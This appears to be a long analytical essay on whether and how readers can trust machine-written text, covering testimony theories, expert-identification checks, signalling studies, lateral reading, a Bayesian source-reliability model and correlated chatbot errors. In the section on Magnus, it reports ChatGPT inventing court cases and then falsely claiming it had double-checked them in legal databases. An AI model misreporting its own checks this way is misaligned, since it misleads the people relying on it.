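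Lackey's account does not by itself support machine testimony because, as Freiman points out, she restricts testimony to persons. The speakers in her cases don't believe what they say, but they are still speakers. Justifying a belief without any speaker takes a further theory, such as reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, describes how the philosopher Billy Wheeler applies this theory to machines. On his view, people can gain justified beliefs from a machine's statements only if the machine is reliable. This test is clear, but a reader who happens on a reliable page may not know that it is reliable, and critics of reliabilism doubt that such luck is enough to justify a belief.

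Users must meet a higher standard under accounts of how instruments justify belief. According to Ernest Sosa, whom Iizuka follows here, a person is justified in believing a thermometer only if it is reliable and the person has some decent ground for assuming so. That ground can be the thermometer's past success or other people's word. Sosa also treats testimony as a kind of instrumental knowledge, with language as the instrument.

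Freiman (2023) objects in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* that this model suits gauges better than chatbots. A fuel gauge shows half full because the fuel in the tank causes it to. A chatbot produces statements in ordinary language, and anyone assessing it needs to consider their content as well as the mechanism that produces them. A track record is also easier to apply to a thermometer, which measures only temperature, than to a chatbot, whose good record on capital cities is little evidence of its accuracy on drug interactions.

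Freiman therefore proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for beliefs that people get from a non-human source that uses ordinary language. In the 2024 paper, Freiman adds the notion of AI-testimony, which has three conditions:

- The output states a claim, or the hearer can infer one from it.
- An AI generated the claim and an algorithm delivered it, with no other person directly involved.
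- Receiving it feels much like hearing or reading the same thing from a person.

Recorded train announcements fail the second condition because no AI composed them. A text message from Freiman's brother fails it for the same reason, even if a phone reads it aloud.

Bell's master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), describes an awkward case for this definition. A student asks several models for an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one and hands it in as her own. Her professor detects the fraud but learns something from the essay about Soviet media. Because the student chose the text, it may not count as AI-testimony, even though the case looks like a model example of learning from machine-written text. The definition is therefore hard to apply to much of the text whose authorship readers cannot check. Bell also complains that a new category does not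 tell anyone when to believe what falls under it, a complaint Iizuka had already made about technology-based belief.

Bell proposes instead that we reason about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, while remembering that they are not. Someone choosing between two AI advisers can ask what she would ask about two human experts, such as how often each has been right and whether anything biases them. The comparison holds as long as no known difference between people and machines affects the answer. Bell lists sincerity and exposure to the consequences of mistakes among these differences, but thinks neither matters to this choice.

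That is too quick, because if Graham is right about why assurances work, exposure to consequences is part of what makes a person's word good evidence. Agreement between models may also be weaker evidence than agreement between doctors, since two models that learned from the same texts may share a mistake that two independently trained doctors would not. Bell's rule is to drop the comparison wherever a difference matters. These points don't refute that rule, but they suggest that readers will have to drop the comparison fairly often.

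Iizuka shifts attention from the source to the reader, who may take a chatbot's answer at face value or may interpret and sift it. Suppose a chatbot is right 60% of the time, and the user correctly recognises 90% of its true statements as true and 90% of its false ones as false. If she believes only the statements that pass, the share of her resulting beliefs that are true is

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 93%

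A good reader can therefore get well-founded beliefs from a mediocre source without any author to trust. But a user who guesses stays at 60%. Iizuka also warns that nobody knows whether the skills people developed for judging one another work on machines. The skill is likely to be weakest where the reader most needs help, because someone who could recognise 90% of false drug warnings would hardly need the website.

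### The views applied

The views apply as follows to a chatbot's answer, a signed article that a model may have written, and a page of unknown origin.

| View | Chatbot's answer | Signed article | Unsigned page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance view | No assurance from the machine | The signature assures readers, but gives a good reason only if the signer took care | No identifiable person has given an assurance |
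| Sparrow and Flenady | A reason if a suitable person vouches for the system | A reason if the signer can stand behind the claims | No reason until someone vouches for it |
| TsviBT | Not testimony | Not the signer's testimony if a model wrote it | Not testimony if a model wrote it |
| Reliabilism | A reason if such answers are usually true | The same | The same, though the reader may be unable to tell |
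| Instrument-based belief | A reason if the user knows of a good record | The writer's old record may not carry over | Usually no known record |
| Freiman | AI-testimony | Probably not AI-testimony, since a person was involved | Depends on facts the reader cannot check |
| Bell | Assess it like a human adviser | Assess signer and model as two sources | Assess it like an unknown informant |

The views that require an author disagree about an article that a model drafts and a person signs. On the assurance view, a cardiologist who signs a model's draft has assured readers that it is true, and they can complain to her if it is false. If she never read the draft, she has still given her assurance, but by Moran's own standard it is a poor reason for belief. TsviBT would deny that the draft is her testimony, although this objection weakens the more she rewrites it. The assurance view seems closer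 to ordinary practice, since we blame a minister for a false statement even if a speechwriter wrote it.

A forwarded message may reach someone it was not meant for, a difficulty the table leaves out. Even if a person wrote the message, Hinchman's account then gives that reader no special reason to believe it. Moran's account could, since it covers overhearers, but only if the reader has grounds for thinking that someone can hold the writer to account. Sanford Goldberg argues that anonymity weakens the expectation that anyone can.

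### What remains when only evidence remains

A model's output can be evidence even if Fricker, Sparrow and Flenady, and TsviBT are all right that it is not testimony. Their claim would rule this out only if words had to be testimony to support a belief, and the parrot and the train announcement are counterexamples. A grapefruit warning with a likelihood ratio of 8 should change the reader's belief by the same amount whether a pharmacist or a model wrote it. The output can even be stronger evidence than testimony, because some machines are more accurate than most people on some questions.

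A reader who has only evidence loses the right to complain, which is part of what keeps human speakers careful. She also loses the right to pass a challenge on to the speaker. If a friend doubts what her pharmacist told her, she can send the friend to the pharmacist, who then has to defend the claim. If the claim came from an unsigned page, she has to defend her own decision to rely on the page.

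The philosopher Nickel gives the example of a man named Frost who says that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. On the assurance view, someone who believes Frost takes his word for it rather than weighing his claim against other evidence and experience. Nobody gives their word in a machine-written page, so the reader has to weigh its claims herself.

Finally, sources become harder to count. TsviBT imagines that Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. David is ready to shun Alice until he learns that Carol and Bob both got their information from Eve, so he has one accuser instead of two. He can find this out by asking them. A reader who finds the same claim on three unsigned pages has nobody to ask, and one model may have written all three.

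### Is doubt about authorship a reason to stop trusting?

A defeater can be a reason to think that a claim is false or that its source is a poor guide. The fact that about a quarter of web pages contain machine-made text has no bearing on whether grapefruit interacts with a particular drug. It can defeat a web page's warning about that interaction only if machine-made pages are a worse guide than human ones on such questions, or if the reader's trust depended on a person having written the page.

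Reductionists never allowed trust by default, so they require the reader to have positive grounds for it. Suppose she trusts health articles because most of those she has checked over the years turned out to be right. People wrote most of those articles. Learning that models now write many of the new ones weakens the inference from old articles to new ones, as it did for the site where a model took over from a retired pharmacist, and so defeats general grounds of this sort. More specific grounds can survive, such as knowing that pharmacists still review every page on a hospital's website, or having checked a site's recent warnings herself.

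Anti-reductionists have more reason to keep trusting text by default. They have always known that some people lie and many make mistakes, but if that were enough to cancel the default, there would be no default left. To be consistent, they must treat machines the same way unless machines do markedly worse. If human-written pages were right 80% of the time and machine-written pages 60%, a collection in which a quarter of the pages were machine-written would be right 75% of the time. Readers should then be somewhat less confident in what they read, but they would not need to withdraw their trust.

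Whether the default covers machine-written text, though, depends on what the default rests on. Thomas Reid based it partly on a natural human tendency to tell the truth, and Hinchman bases the hearer's entitlement on the speaker's invitation. On accounts like these, machine-written text never fell under the default. A reader who cannot tell whether a machine wrote a text is then unsure whether she ever had a default entitlement to believe it, so her uncertainty about authorship is not strictly a defeater. An anti-reductionist can avoid this result by extending the default to any intelligible statement that someone or something presents as true. But that also extends it to pages that a careless site owner generated by the thousand and never read, which makes the old charge of gullibility harder to answer.

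The kind of claim matters more than either theory suggests. A model can be right about how grapefruit affects a drug without having taken it, but an unsigned post about a year of sleepless nights on the same drug is worth reading only if someone had those nights. If readers learn that models invent a large share of such posts, they have a strong reason to stop taking them at face value, whether they side with Hume or with Reid. A detector that identified AI-written posts could not restore their trust, because some people who did lose sleep will have asked a model to write their post.

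## Which signs of a reliable source still work?

A reader who cannot tell whether a drug warning is false has to look for signs that its source is reliable. Philosophers worked on this problem long before chatbots, often by imagining two experts who disagree. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice, who would not rely on any opinion of her own about the subject, can reasonably believe one expert over the other. Jurors face this choice when each side calls its own medical witness.

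Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might have:

- the arguments each expert gives
- the agreement of other experts
- appraisals by "meta-experts", including degrees and licences
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Much of an expert's argument is *esoteric*, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. She may still learn something from watching two experts argue. If one has a rebuttal for every point and the other has none, the first probably knows more. Goldman was warier of treating quick, smooth answers as a sign of expertise, because they can also come from coaching.

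Agreement is evidence only when the people who agree are at least partly independent. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word, no matter how many there are. Credentials are also a kind of agreement, because examiners certify trainees who have mastered what the examiners themselves accept. Readers therefore can't use a field's credentials to detect a bias that the whole field shares.

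A source's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies funded by drug companies.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, though it is not obvious how a novice could score an expert's past answers. His solution is that a question only experts can answer now may be easy for anyone to check later. Only astronomers can say today whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check. Similarly, a novice can check a mechanic's advice about a repair by seeing whether the car runs afterward. Once novices have verified a few experts this way, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend. Goldman admits that a juror rarely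 has such a record, and a later reply to him, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can reliably get from conflicting testimony to a better-justified judgement.

A reader who doesn't know who wrote a page can't check the author's credentials, interests or track record, only those of the website or publisher. She can still read the arguments, but a model can supply a rebuttal to any objection in seconds, so answering every objection is a weaker sign of knowledge than it was in 2001. She can also check whether experts agree with the claim, whoever wrote it.

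### Five everyday checks

Most readers use quicker methods to judge claims they find online. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus examines five common ones and argues that they all fail with chatbots. His examples come from 2023, when ChatGPT could not look anything up. Current systems search the web, cite pages and run calculations, which changes some of his conclusions more than others.

People often accept a claim because it comes from an established authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot be one, because it has a model of what people write but no independent model of the world. He adopts Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of "bullshit", speech produced with no concern for its truth, and holds that a chatbot can produce nothing else. A language model trained on everything people have written about chess might play decently for a while and then make an illegal move, or tell a story about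 Bobby Fischer. Magnus also recalls two American lawyers who were fined for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases.

A current system with access to those databases can make that check. Magnus himself observed that accurate citation can be done with ordinary database lookups, and a chatbot can run one, or pass a chess position to a chess program. When a chatbot links to a court's own copy of a decision, though, the authority comes from the court, and a careful lawyer opens the link in case the chatbot has misreported the decision.

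Whether an AI system could earn authority of its own depends on its record. Goldman defines expertise as having many true beliefs and the ability to reach more, and does not require a concern for truth. A machine could meet this definition if we count its answers instead of beliefs. Magnus doubts that anyone can compile a meaningful record for a chatbot, because its accuracy varies with the version, the topic and the wording of the question. That seems a good reason to keep separate records for each topic and version, rather than none.

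These improvements help little with an unsigned page, because the reader cannot tell whether a model wrote it or, if one did, whether it looked anything up. References help only if the reader checks them, because a model can add a list of references as easily as another paragraph.

A second check is style. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics. Magnus explains this using the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans's distinction between fluency in a field's language (interactional expertise) and the ability to do its work (contributory expertise). The two tend to go together in people, because anyone who learns to talk like a physicist picks up some physics. Chatbots can have the fluency without the ability. Of the five verdicts, this one has held up best, because newer models are right more often but write their wrong answers just as fluently as their right ones.

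Readers can also ask whether the content is plausible. Magnus asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which holds roughly that scientists must weigh how bad it would be to be wrong when they decide what to accept. According to one answer, the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who knows no philosophy can see that this is false, because the name includes neither Popper nor Lewis. Magnus concludes that readers can still doubt a chatbot's claim because it is implausible, but should not believe one because it is plausible. When a person sincerely asserts something plausible, that may be reason enough to believe it, but ChatGPT's answers did not indicate which claims were only guesses.

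Current models make fewer blunders of this kind, so the check catches fewer errors than it did, and the errors that remain are probably the plausible ones. But text from current models often labels guesses, which restores some of the warning those blunders gave readers, provided the labels appear where the mistakes are.

Magnus's fourth method, which he calls calibration, is to test a source on questions whose answers one already knows and trust it on others if it passes. This works with people because it would be a coincidence if a source's knowledge ended exactly where the reader's does. When Magnus asked ChatGPT directly about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, it answered that it had no information. When he instead began with inductive risk, a much-discussed related topic, the answer could be pretty good. But when he then asked how the thesis related to inductive risk, he got several paragraphs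 that were often terrible. A user who knew about inductive risk and tested ChatGPT on it would have gone on to believe those paragraphs.

Only a handful of papers use the thesis's name, and a system that searches would probably find them, so the example may well fail today. The problem remains wherever a system answers familiar questions well and obscure related ones badly, because readers can test only the familiar ones. The woman with the new prescription would therefore do best to test a chatbot on interactions her pharmacist has already explained. She can test a website the same way, if she picks recent pages.

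The last method, sampling, is to consult several sources and believe only what more than one supports. It assumes that the sources would not all make the same mistake. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once, because their mistakes may not be independent. Magnus adds that a reader who plans to consult conventional sources anyway doesn't need the chatbot. That was a fair point in 2023, but a chatbot that searches is now a fast way to find those sources.

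### Why good writing used to count

Suppose a pharmacist can write a convincing article about a drug in two hours, while someone who knows no pharmacology needs twenty, mostly to learn what pharmacologists think and how they put it. If each is willing to spend up to ten hours on the article, only the pharmacist will write it, and readers can infer knowledge from good prose. If a model cuts both times to five minutes, both people will publish, and readers can no longer make that inference, even though the prose is as good as before.

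The economist Michael Spence described signals of this kind in 1973. They are informative because people who lack the quality in question find them harder to produce. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for such a signal on Freelancer.com, where people apply for small jobs with a short written proposal and a price. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs advertised between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely each one addressed the particular job.

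Before ChatGPT, most applicants spent under two minutes reading the job advertisement and writing a proposal. But those who spent longer wrote more closely tailored proposals and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, so employers had good reason to prefer a tailored proposal.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 with the site's own AI tool) |
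| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a one-standard-deviation better score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Does more time go with a higher score? | Yes | Yes without the site's tool; with it, more time goes with a lower score |
| Does a higher score predict a five-star job? | Yes | No |

The later sample of completed jobs is smaller (1,659, down from 8,185) but large enough to rule out a link between score and rating as strong as the old one. Scores also varied more than before, so the proposals had not all become alike. Time spent on an application still predicted good work in 2024, but employers cannot see it and could no longer infer it from the writing. They had become less willing to pay for a tailored proposal, though perhaps not by enough, since they still gave tailoring more than half its old weight when it no longer predicted how the job would go.

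Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market with no written signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Reputation could not replace the written signal, because everything employers could see about a worker apart from the proposal and the price explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. These figures come from a model of one market for cheap coding jobs, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

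Other studies of job applications mostly find effects in the same direction. Cui, Dias and Ye studied the same platform and found that workers wrote 17% of cover letters with its AI tool after the launch, plus an unknown number with outside chatbots. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants. The better letters did not lead to more interviews, because AI mainly improved standard passages, which influence recruiters less. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves, but recruiters can reward those letters only if they can identify them.

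The economist Bo Cowgill is less sure that the signal always weakens. Discussing *Does AI Cheapen Talk*, a forthcoming paper, he argued that AI reduces the differences between applicants under some conditions and makes skill easier to see under others. For instance, if able people get more out of the tools, their work could stand out further. According to the Freelancer.com figures, this had not happened there by mid-2024.

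*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. It measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length, and checked whether papers posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI help, but with a worse chance among those a detector flagged as AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference.

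Researchers with weaker results may have relied more on AI, so the study does not show that using AI makes a paper worse. The detector also covered only abstracts and surely missed authors who had heavily edited the AI's text. Whatever the cause, if complex prose is a good sign in one group of papers and a bad sign in the other, a reader who cannot tell the groups apart learns very little from it. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on an author's pedigree and institution. These are credentials in Goldman's sense, and relying on them would hurt the capable outsiders whom AI has helped to write good English.

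### Readers still respond to polish

Employers on Freelancer.com began to give less weight to good proposals within months of ChatGPT's release. They read many applications and soon find out how the job went. Most readers don't get that kind of feedback, and there is evidence that good prose still impresses them.

For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from each person's rating, notes or draft, which the person could edit to reflect their opinion. People changed the model's version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

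On a 100-point scale, readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer, and their writers about 8 points more confident. The odds that a reader would place the writer at a higher level of education were about five times as high. Writers who had seemed least confident when writing without AI gained 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who had seemed most confident gained fewer than three. The AI assistance therefore removed some of the differences that readers used to tell writers apart.

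Further experiments tested whether these impressions affect what readers do. In one, 802 people chose how much of 20 pence to give a paragraph's writer, who would receive triple what they gave and could return some of it. They gave about 1.6 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In another, with nearly 8,000 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the originals did. The extra shift was 2.9 points when the AI version had greatly changed how the writer came across, but there was none when it had barely changed that impression.

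The effects are small, and the money game measures trust in a stranger's generosity more than trust in their accuracy. Opinion paragraphs also can't be graded as true or false, so the study cannot show that readers came to believe more falsehoods. It does suggest that many people still treat polished writing as a sign that the writer is well informed and trustworthy. The readers had no hint that AI might be involved, but most people who encounter such text don't get one either.

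### Names that belong to nobody

A byline can name someone who does not exist, though it seems a stronger sign of reliability than prose because it appears to identify someone with a reputation to lose. In the summer of 2025, articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran began to appear under the names of seven invented journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operation got nearly 100 articles published or republished in roughly a dozen outlets by October 2026. Most of the outlets were small or midsize, but one had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators, whose accounts appeared to be in Iran, used ChatGPT to improve long articles and prepare pitches to editors.

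One of the seven was "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly a freelance writer. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that a small Florida newspaper ran a column under that name warning Americans about the consequences of war with Iran, and that similar pieces appeared on Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), the operators gave their invented writers biographies, mostly with homes in the United States, and accounts on Facebook, Instagram and X. An editor who looked the writer up would have found what seemed to be a real person, and each published article made the next pitch more convincing.

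People were inventing journalists long before chatbots existed, and OpenAI said the operation closely resembled pre-AI ones, with some of the work made easier. The same operators' social media comments drew few likes or replies, and NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that campaigns aimed at established outlets seemed to reach more people than those built on fake accounts. Readers of the Florida paper relied on its editors to check who Hoskins was.

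OpenAI exposed a Russian operation in the same report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Its organisers ran a research centre in Latin America and hired local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published was original research that these employees had done in good faith. A detector would have been right to classify it as human work, but readers lacked Goldman's fourth kind of evidence, knowledge of the interests behind the centre.

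### Leaving the page

Whoever runs a website controls its prose, references, biographies and portraits, which makes them weak signs of reliability. Professional fact-checkers therefore open new tabs and find out what others say about a site before they spend time on it, a habit that Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew named lateral reading.

Wineburg and McGrew (2019), in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. In one task they compared pages on bullying from two medical bodies. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional association in its field, with tens of thousands of members. The American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites look professional. The fact-checkers all quickly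 judged the Academy more reliable because they looked up the two organisations. Historians often rated the sites as about equal, and most of the students preferred the College. Many of them had stayed on the pages, reading closely and weighing features such as the logo, layout and references.

The historians had difficulty even though they evaluate sources for a living. Close reading serves them well in an archive, where they usually know a lot about where a document came from. But when they read an unfamiliar website closely, they gave the College's designers more chances to impress them.

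People can learn the fact-checkers' habit. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral reading on the open Internet*, tested six 50-minute lessons in high-school government classes with 499 students, including a comparison group. Students who took the lessons improved more than the comparison group at judging whether online sources were credible. The lessons took place before ChatGPT, so the study didn't test how well the skill works on a web full of machine-written pages.

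Searching online to evaluate a false news story can also make people more likely to believe it. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in five experiments, concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites. This does not contradict Wineburg and McGrew, whose fact-checkers chose carefully which results to open and checked who was behind a site as well as whether its story appeared elsewhere. Advice to look a story up is therefore incomplete without guidance on choosing and checking the results.

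Lateral reading suits machine-written text in one respect, because it doesn't depend on how well a page is written. The woman with the grapefruit warning can check it against the leaflet that came with her drug, or the medicines regulator's website, without knowing who wrote it. The method is weaker when models have also written the other sources she finds. A search engine may answer her query with an AI summary that draws on the page she is trying to check, and someone can generate a network of sites that support one another's claims for very little money.

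A reader who searched for Ervin B. Hoskins, one of the seven Iranian bylines, would have found him in several publications and might have taken that as confirmation, although one group had placed all the articles. Another of the seven, "Michael Harrison", was easier to catch in principle. Iran Journal notes that the name had already come up in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. From then on, a suspicious editor could have found the connection, but the name is so common that she would have needed to add "Iran" to her search.

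## How much should a report of unknown origin change a belief?

Suppose the woman with the new prescription found the grapefruit warning on an unsigned page and could not find out who runs the site. She would still have to decide how much the warning should change her mind. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model for such cases in 2003. Real sources do not behave quite as the model assumes, but Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, consider it a plausible account of the least a reader can assume about a source she knows almost nothing about.

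In the model, a source is either reliable or unreliable. A reliable source reports a claim if it is true and never reports it if it is false. An unreliable source reports the claim with a fixed probability, *a*, whether or not it is true. The reader cannot tell which kind a source is, so she assigns a probability, *r*, to its being reliable.

If the claim is true, the report could come from a reliable source or from an unreliable one that happened to make it, so its probability is *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source would report it, and the probability is (1 − *r*)*a*. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

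(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) / ((1 − *r*)*a*)

When *r* and *a* are both 0.5, the ratio is 0.75/0.25, or 3. A reader who thought the claim 50% likely should now think it 75% likely, and one who thought it 5% likely should raise that estimate to only about 14%.

The report should also change her opinion of the source. If *h* is the probability she gave the claim beforehand, her trust in the source afterwards is

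*hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

Her trust falls from 50% to about 9% after the claim she thought 5% likely, because improbable claims come mostly from unreliable sources. A claim she thought 90% likely would instead raise it from 50% to 64%. A report raises her trust if she thought the claim more likely than *a*, and lowers it if she thought the claim less likely.

### Adding doubt about the author

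Now suppose that either a pharmacist or a careless site owner wrote the page. The pharmacist's *r* is 0.8 and the site owner's is 0.2, while *a* is 0.5 for both. A warning from the pharmacist has a likelihood ratio of 9, and one from the site owner has a ratio of 1.5. If the two authors are equally likely, the warning's ratio is 3.

The reader has to average the probabilities before dividing. If the drug does react with grapefruit, the pharmacist publishes the warning 90% of the time and the site owner 60%, for an average of 75%. If it does not, they publish it 10% and 40% of the time, for an average of 25%. Dividing 75% by 25% gives a ratio of 3. Averaging the two separate ratios, 9 and 1.5, would give 5.25, which is too high because most false warnings come from the site owner.

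The woman initially gave the interaction a 20% chance. Her estimate should rise to 69% if she knows the pharmacist wrote the page, to 27% if she knows the site owner did, and to 43% if she cannot tell.

Her doubt about the author matters here only because the two authors differ in reliability. If both had an *r* of 0.5, finding out which of them wrote the page would leave her at 43%. The same is true when one possible author is a person and the other is a machine. In this model, the thinking behind a text affects belief only through *r* and *a*, so if machine-written drug pages were right more often than human ones, learning that a detector had flagged the page as machine-written should raise her confidence in the warning.

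### When a computer can check the claim

For a few claims, the author's reliability hardly matters. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic posted a proof of VP ≠ VNP, Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that, roughly, some calculations built only from additions and multiplications have no fast method. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that the 70-page paper credits only the model Claude. The paper came with about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Less than four hours later, OpenAI posted its own proof, which used a different route.

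A careless author can announce a false theorem, but Lean will almost never accept a proof of it. Suppose, for illustration, that one false theorem in a million passed the check and that every true one did. The careful author's ratio would rise from 9 to 9 million, and the careless author's from 1.5 to 1.5 million. In either case, someone who had given the theorem a 1% chance of being true should now be more than 99.99% sure of it. Anyone who doubts that Lean accepted the proof can download the files and run the check again.

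Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim in ordinary mathematical language. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news article, someone still has to check that no condition is missing and no definition has changed. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain problems. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's machine-checked proof covered a weaker theorem than the one the company had announced.

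Readers of such a proof therefore depend on whoever compared the two statements, who may have no connection to the proof's writer. Comparing the statements is also much less work than following 73,000 lines of proof. Few everyday claims can be checked with anything like Lean, though a claim about the last train can be checked against a railway timetable.

### When someone wants the claim believed

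A supplement seller will say that the supplement works whether or not it does. In the model, that puts *a* at 1. At the other extreme, suppose a stranger says which one of 100 drugs a manufacturer has recalled. Someone who was guessing would name any particular drug only 1% of the time, so *a* is 0.01. The likelihood ratios are very different:

| Chance that the source is reliable (*r*) | *a* = 0.01 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 |
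|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 401 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 26 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

How much a report should change a belief depends on how often the source would make that particular claim if it were false, which can differ greatly from how often the source is wrong in general. A stranger who is often wrong can still provide good evidence about a detail that nobody would have reason to invent. The seller's praise is weak evidence even at an *r* of 0.5, and a reader should probably give a seller a lower *r* as well.

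A model can produce precise details as easily as vague ones, and precision alone does not make them good evidence. The ratio of 101 depends on a wrong source picking its drug at random. If someone has told a model to write a hundred pages saying that a competitor's drug has been recalled, *a* for that drug is close to 1.

### Several pages that agree

Readers often look for a second source. If two independent sources, each with a ratio of 3, report the same claim, the ratios multiply to 9, but if one copied the other, the ratio stays at 3. If copying is as likely as not, the reader again averages the probabilities before dividing, and gets 4.2. The table extends this to more sources, all of which make the claim.

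| Sources that agree | All independent | All copies of one | Even chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 27 | 3 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 3 | 3.2 |

In the last column, ten sources that agree are weaker evidence than two. Each source would report a true claim only 75% of the time, so ten independent sources would all report it less than 6% of the time. When all ten agree, they are far more likely to have copied than to have reported independently, so together they are little stronger evidence than one report.

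When sources are independent, agreement on something odd can be very strong evidence. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose each source has an *r* of 0.5. One report that a particular drug out of 100 is the one recalled raises its probability from 1% to about 50%, and a second independent report raises it to 99%. For a yes-or-no claim that starts at 50%, with *a* at 0.5, one report raises the probability to 75% and a second raises it only to 90%. Agreement is weaker evidence here because two people who are guessing will often give the same yes-or-no answer but will seldom name the same drug.

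Agreement can also restore trust in a source. After one report of a claim that the reader thought 5% likely, her trust in its source fell from 50% to 9%. If independent sources then report the same claim, her trust in the original source rises to 21% after the second report, 39% after the third and 54% after the fourth. Madsen and colleagues found the same fall and recovery when they tested people. Trust fell again when participants learned that the sources had all been taught the same school of thought.

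### Do different chatbots count as different sources?

Someone who doubts one chatbot can ask another, and the pages she finds online may come from several models. But there is good evidence that models' mistakes are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when different companies had made them.

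In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent voters of the same accuracy. Kohli estimates that panels of people were roughly twice as independent.

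Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they shared errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

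*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

This number measures how much shared errors reduce the information in an average vote. On some tasks, the three models together may still be more than slightly better than one. The studies used questions with a fixed set of answers, and models writing freely may repeat one another's mistakes more or less often. Even so, it is a mistake to multiply the likelihood ratios of three chatbots as if their reports were independent.

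Asking the same chatbot again provides even weaker evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers from GPT-4.1, an older model, to difficult science questions that were each asked 50 times. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

Checking a claim against a different kind of source helps more than checking it against a similar one. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models had little correlation with those of small open models, although the small models were much less accurate. A patient information leaflet is accurate and is a different kind of source from a chatbot, so it is a much better check on a chatbot's drug warning than a second chatbot.

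### When is a claim worth checking?

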